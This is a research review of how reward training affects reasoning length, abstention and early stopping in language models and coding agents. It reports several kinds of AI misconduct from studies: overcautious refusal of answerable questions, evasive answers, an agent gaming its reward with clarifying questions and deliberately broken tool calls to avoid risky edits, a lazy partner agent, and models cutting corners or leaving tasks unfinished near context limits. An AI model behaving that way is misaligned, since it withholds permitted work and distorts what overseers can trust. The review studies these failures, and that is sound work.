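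*First Try Matters* (2025) examined two other models before and after reinforcement learning, and separated gains from the first answer in a trace from gains from later reflection. Almost all of the improvement came from better first answers. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 percentage points from first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. The reward did not depend on whether rechecking helped enough to justify the extra tokens, so training put little direct pressure on the models to stop doing it.

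Imitation can produce overthinking without any reward. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) studied questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Fine-tuning a model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to such questions made its answers much longer and made it less likely to say that a question couldn't be answered. The researchers suspect that the habit began with R1's reward training and spread through imitation. Their experiment supports the spread through imitation but doesn't test whether reward training started the habit. Wu and colleagues likewise found that training a base model on example solutions instead of rewards lengthened its answers to easy questions.

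Zhai and colleagues make the much stronger claim that when a reward depends only on the outcome, no finite average length is optimal, whatever the model or algorithm. The proof they offer can hold only if more thinking always improves the chance of success at least slightly. If accuracy peaks at some length and then falls, as several of the studies above found, the best length under such a reward is finite. Training also need not make traces ever longer, since the audio model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing under a reward for correct answers.

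*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that answers often get shorter early in reinforcement learning and longer later on. Comparing a base model with a single later version could therefore suggest that reward shortens answers or that it lengthens them, depending on when training stopped.

### Too little thinking on hard problems

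In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) score both problems together, but they use "underthinking" to mean too little reasoning on a hard task. For easy questions, they measure the share of answers that are correct and stay within a thinking budget, averaged over budgets up to 1,000 tokens. For hard tasks, they measure ordinary accuracy. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

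| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, easy | Thinking tokens, easy | Budgeted score, easy | Accuracy, hard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |
| Thinking on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |

The two modes get almost the same combined score for opposite reasons. Among 33 models tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 71.1. GPT-OSS-120B scored 68.3, using an average of only 154 thinking tokens on easy questions and getting 57.9% of the hard ones right. A model that thinks briefly on easy questions can therefore still do well on hard ones.

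The benefit of thinking on hard tasks is partly a result of how Aggarwal and colleagues selected them. They kept only tasks on which a small thinking model clearly beat a large non-thinking one. Qwen3-8B uses the same weights with thinking on or off, so comparing the two modes shows the effect of thinking but not which part of training led the model to think too much or too little.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence of models thinking less when they should think more. It tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, such as Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Thinking tokens rose with difficulty at first, then began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed to zero, although most models were far below their output limits. The fall was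 largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that models were cutting their answers short rather than failing to reason. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and at least one model had written that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. In a small trial, several models wrote a correct program to solve the puzzle for 15 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must share a small boat, had no solution.

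Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They also noted that models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 of the 64,000 available tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they have. But the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40, which fits a reasoning error better than stopping early.

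In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers explain the model's failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. It still struggled from about eight disks, so long answers weren't the only problem. It used fewer tokens in total on the larger puzzles, partly because each attempt ended at the first mistake. When two copies of the model worked together, they kept using many tokens while stuck in loops. Puzzle size was also a poor measure of difficulty. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, the model handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat but had most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-person boat.

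Newer models can also write less on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, their average length fell from 79,100 tokens to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models also switched strategies more often per 1,000 tokens, which suggests that they dropped each approach sooner. But Kimi K2.6's average across all attempts, including successful ones, rose from 59,200 tokens to 64,100.

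Some of these changes may occur because the problems are unfamiliar. In experiments with mazes, *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that trace length followed difficulty only when the mazes resembled those used in training. Very large puzzles are probably rare in training data too, so a shorter trace need not mean that the model recognised the puzzle as too hard.

The puzzle experiments don't show whether reward caused the fall in effort. All the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested showed the fall, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating R1. A model can therefore show it without direct reward training, although the distilled model could have inherited the pattern from R1. They also compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but V3 has no separate thinking phase, so it provides no earlier thinking length to compare with R1's. A better test would give the same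 solvable puzzles to successive versions of one model during reward training, and to a copy trained only on examples of long reasoning written by people.

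## Has reward taught models to stop early or give up?

Reward has taught models to stop early or give up in some settings. Controlled experiments show that reward can teach a model to decline questions it could answer, and one developer saw a coding agent learn to avoid risky edits. There is less evidence that reward makes agents abandon long tasks. The best-known reports of that behaviour describe finished models, so they can't show whether reward caused it.

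The strongest evidence comes from comparing two copies of the same model trained under different rewards. A change during a single training run is weaker evidence, because training alters many things at once.

### Evasive answers in early chat models

In an early case, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded models for being helpful on ordinary requests and harmless on deliberately provocative ones (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

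Their explanation is that "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. A model only has to recognise a harmful request to give that reply, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Raters had picked the more harmful of two replies to each provocative prompt, so the training data showed the model what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looks like.

Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, which supports this explanation, though it was not a controlled test. The explanation also fits an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a harmlessness reward model tended to give longer answers lower scores.

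Anthropic's next method replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements, guided by written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that the new models were virtually never evasive. In its tests, raters were told to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies. By that standard, models trained with the older method got worse late in training, probably because they became more evasive. Training on preferences can therefore produce evasive answers or largely remove them, depending on what it rewards.

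### Rewards for admitting ignorance

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model loses nothing by guessing. Developers therefore often give +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so abstaining earns more reward whenever $p$ is below 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. If abstaining earns $r$ instead of 0, this threshold becomes $(1+r)/2$.

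*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied $r$ while training two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know".

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite-2B correct | Granite-2B abstains | Qwen-4B correct | Qwen-4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
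| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

The comparison is controlled, and the effect is far too large to be chance, even with only about 100 test questions. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining could never earn more on average than a random guess among four options, and neither model abstained.

Whether the extra abstention was excessive depends on the stakes. With a reward of +0.3 for abstaining, Qwen's correct and wrong answers each fell by about 17 percentage points after training, so it had apparently stopped answering questions it had an even chance of getting right. Under that reward, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 65%, but a student revising for an exam might prefer the guesses.

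Granite's abstention on every question is harder to justify. Abstaining earned 0.30 per question, while the version trained with a reward of 0 would have earned about 0.32 if scored the same way. The difference is small, but it suggests that always abstaining had no advantage even under that scoring.

The reward's effect depended on the starting model. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and with $r=-0.25$ it never abstained afterwards. When Jha and colleagues first trained it to imitate "I don't know" answers to questions it had got wrong, it abstained 81% of the time after training with the same reward.

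### Refusing questions the model can answer

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of excess abstention. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, some of which it usually got right and many of which it usually got wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer was large enough that answering every question lost points on average. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal that ended the reply.

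The researchers then tested 500 other questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In a control run, the reward had no effect on the hard questions, and everything else was the same. The median probability of answering stayed at 1. The penalties on hard questions had therefore taught the model to refuse easy ones.

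To see how this happens, let $\sigma$ be the probability of answering a question and $v$ the number from which the model computes it, with $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If $m$ is the average score for answering, training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ moves $v$ in proportion to

$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value. If every question had its own $v$, only the questions with a negative $m$ would move toward refusal. But the questions share parameters, so the hard ones drag down $v$ for all of them.

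The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ then makes recovery slow. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. A model that hardly ever answers has few chances to learn that answering can increase its reward, and the pull back towards the starting model weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

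A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, stayed that way for about 6,000 updates, and then recovered. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would produce a loss, and they did not test refusals in free text. They suggest that other projects avoided runaway refusal because those projects' training questions were easier for the model or came with retrieved information.

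The training formula can make matters worse. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one gives a wrong answer that loses 4.5 points. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the penalty were 1 point. So when answers are rare, the chance of being right at which answering breaks even with abstaining falls from the intended 82% to 50%. This didn't cause the collapse in the full-model runs, which left out the division.

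*KARL* (2026) describes a similar failure with the ordinary +1, 0 and −1 scheme, in which the model abstains too much early on and then collapses irreversibly. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always gets a positive advantage. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, counters this by lowering the reward for refusing when the model could probably answer, or when refusals become too common across a batch. Che and colleagues instead make the model answer every question and report its confidence, and leave the decision to abstain until after training.

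Rewarding only correct answers can cause another kind of early stopping. When a user reveals the requirements gradually over a conversation, this reward encourages the model to attempt a full solution at every turn, according to *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025). To counter this, the paper also rewards abstaining, which in this setting gives the model a reason to wait.

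### A coding agent that avoided risky edits

An agent works through many steps, using tools to read files, run programs or search the web. The most direct report of reward teaching an agent to avoid work comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Part of the reward for its coding model, Composer, depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. It also learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training data left attempts with broken calls out of the negative examples.

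Editing rates would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward, after which they stabilised. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary before-and-after observation, though a parallel run with the old reward would have been stronger still. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the original reward never penalised asking too many.

### An agent that left the work to its partner

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied two agents that solve maths problems in turns. One plans and checks progress, and the other carries out the steps. Both use the same model with different instructions, and both receive the same reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often produced blank replies or copied what the first agent had written.

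To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents influenced the predictions before training. During training, the second agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems.

Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula, which divides each rollout's loss by its number of turns. Short successes therefore get more reinforcement per turn, just as GRPO's division by tokens gives them more per token. Short failures also get a larger penalty per turn, not a smaller one as Zhang and colleagues argue. The net effect again depends on the mix of successes and failures.

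Their full remedy removes the division and adds rewards for influential turns and useful restarts. Putting the division back lowered scores on all four benchmarks they tested, for example from 52.3% to 47.9% on a set of olympiad problems. This is controlled evidence that the division hurts accuracy, but it doesn't show that the division causes the laziness. Removing the division alone did not fully solve the problem.

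The shared reward is another possible explanation, since the second agent gains nothing by working if its partner can find the answer alone. The case is also a doubtful example of giving up, because the pair still finished the task. On average across seven benchmarks, the trained 7-billion-parameter pair scored slightly higher than the untrained pair (52.0% against 50.2%), although a single agent trained with GRPO scored higher than both.

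### A length penalty that spared persistence

A coding agent can also learn to finish sooner without giving up more often. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to fix software problems and used this reward for a completed, successful run:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1, & n \le N,\\ 1-\alpha\ln(n/N), & n > N,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ counts the tokens the model wrote, $N$ is a free allowance and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each doubling beyond the allowance costs the same amount. A run that fixes the problem but hits a limit on turns, tokens or time earns 0.5, and every failure earns zero. An agent therefore gains by ending its run promptly once the fix works, but gains nothing by quitting before that.

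Training also skipped tasks where all attempts succeeded or all failed. This avoids the strong push towards the shortest correct answer that Arora and Zanette found with GRPO's division.

The solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 39.4% to 61.5% over five rounds of training. Kim and colleagues added the length penalty in the third round, after reasoning had grown longer and training more expensive. The penalty limited further growth in tokens without noticeably harming performance, and the solve rate rose from 53.1% to 61.5% over the last three rounds.

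They also tested the model with different software for connecting it to its tools. With that software, it used 87 turns on average, compared with 101 before training, and reached the turn limit in 9.8% of runs instead of 31.6%. It also solved more problems (56.4% against 43.8%). The comparison covers all of training, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but the results look much more like brevity than giving up.

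Premature termination accounted for 7% of the remaining failures, or under 3% of all tasks. In a few late failures that came closer to giving up, the agent found the right files but submitted a fix it acknowledged was incomplete, often after judging the task too hard. The starting model may have done this too, so these cases can't be attributed to the reward.

Other evidence suggests that reward doesn't generally teach models to quit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that multi-turn training helps mostly after errors and late in long runs. It may help less, or even hurt, when the agent is allowed only a few steps.

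Reward can also make an agent stop less often. In Wheeler and Lofwall's *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a small controller chose when a code-writing model should run tests or finish. It chose to finish 4% of the time when rewarded for intermediate steps, compared with 19% under a reward that deducted costs. With the intermediate reward, episodes were nearly three times as long, as the classical per-step rule predicts, and none of the held-out problems passed in any of five runs.

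### When is stopping good judgement?

An agent that stops with budget left shows good judgement if the expected value of continuing is less than the cost, and if it makes clear that the task is unfinished. Suppose a fix is worth $40 and continuing would cost $3. Stopping is good judgement if the chance of success is 5%, because the expected value of continuing is only $2, but it is abandonment if the chance is 20%, because the expected value is $8.

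*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) builds this trade-off into the reward by letting the model quit and assigning a fixed value to doing so. When the model quits, the system refuses to answer or hands the problem to something else. Raising the value makes the model quit more often.

Developers have a practical reason to want models to stop early. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) cites evidence that agents stop only after many unnecessary steps. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a small separate model on completed runs to predict failure. This model reads the agent's last three steps at regular intervals and ends the run if its failure score crosses a threshold.

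The table shows its effect on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on two sets of software problems. Liang and colleagues had let every run finish, so they knew which stopped runs would have succeeded.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs stopped | 3 of 306 | 40 of 144 |
| Failing runs stopped | 6 of 119 | 30 of 69 |
| Change in cost per solved problem | −4.5% | −24.2% |

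On Pro, more than half of the runs the monitor stopped would have succeeded. The cost per solved problem still fell, because the monitor avoided about 45% of the running costs while losing 28% of the solutions. Stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved problem when the share of costs avoided exceeds the share of solutions lost plus the cost of monitoring. A company with thousands of interchangeable tasks might accept that trade, but someone with one important bug to fix probably would not.

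*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model to recognise when it has enough information, whereas StopLoss predicts failure. In the medical task, a model reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides when to stop asking questions. The researchers looked for an exchange that sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, then replaced it with an uninformative one. The model learned to stop after the original exchange, to continue after the replacement, and to explain why.

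This method beat ordinary imitation of good stopping points, which had mostly taught the model to stop once a conversation got long, regardless of its content. On competition maths, the method improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Most of the learning came from these examples. When Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, with +1 for a correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for a wrong one, the medical conversations tended to get longer. Maths reasoning also became slightly longer but no more accurate. Rewarding good stopping decisions therefore doesn't necessarily make a model stop earlier.

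### Wrapping up near a context limit

The best-known reports of a model stopping early concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported Cognition's finding that the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room left. Developers call this "context anxiety".

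Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own tests on long coding tasks. Summarising earlier work to free up space wasn't enough to prevent it, but starting a fresh agent with an empty context window and a handover note worked better. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that Cognition addressed this by turning on a million-token window.

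An agent that continues a project in a fresh session may see the progress so far and wrongly declare the whole project finished, according to ericfode's summary of Anthropic's advice, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. A missing record of the remaining work could explain this even if the agent has not learned a tendency to quit.

All of this evidence comes from models that had already been trained. Cognition's and Anthropic's remedies changed the model's circumstances without retraining it, which suggests that the apparent limit triggered the behaviour, but they don't show how the model came to react that way. Reward could have produced the reaction by favouring runs that finish before the limit cuts them off. The model could also have learned it from examples in which people or other models hurry to finish.

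### Separating reward from other causes

Early stopping has several possible causes, and each calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward, with the same starting model and data | Early stopping rises or falls with the reward |
| Imitated text | The examples used before reward training | Early stopping is already present before any reward |
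| Context limit | The window size or the number of remaining tokens shown | The stopping point moves with the apparent limit |
| Instructions to be economical | The wording of the prompt | Early stopping fades when the instruction goes |
| Tool software | The rule for ending a run | The same model stops at a different point |

The tool software can greatly affect how a model's runs end and how many tasks it solves. Before training, the model behind FrogNano hit the turn limit in about 96% of runs with software that required a special action to finish. When Kim and colleagues switched to a simpler system, in which any reply without a tool call ends the run, the model's solve rate rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. Under a rule like that, a model that describes its next step without calling a tool would end the run by accident, which an observer could easily mistake for giving up.

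Instructions can also hide or reveal a learned habit. When Zhang and colleagues told the trained pair of agents to avoid trivial replies, the second agent contributed more, but still less than before training, so the prompt only partly explained the behaviour.

The most useful test for Sonnet 4.5 would compare versions saved before and after reward training. Researchers could give both versions the same half-finished tasks and vary only how many tokens appeared to remain. If the later version wrapped up sooner at the same apparent limit, the training between the two versions would be responsible. Repeating that training with a different reward would show whether the reward was the cause.
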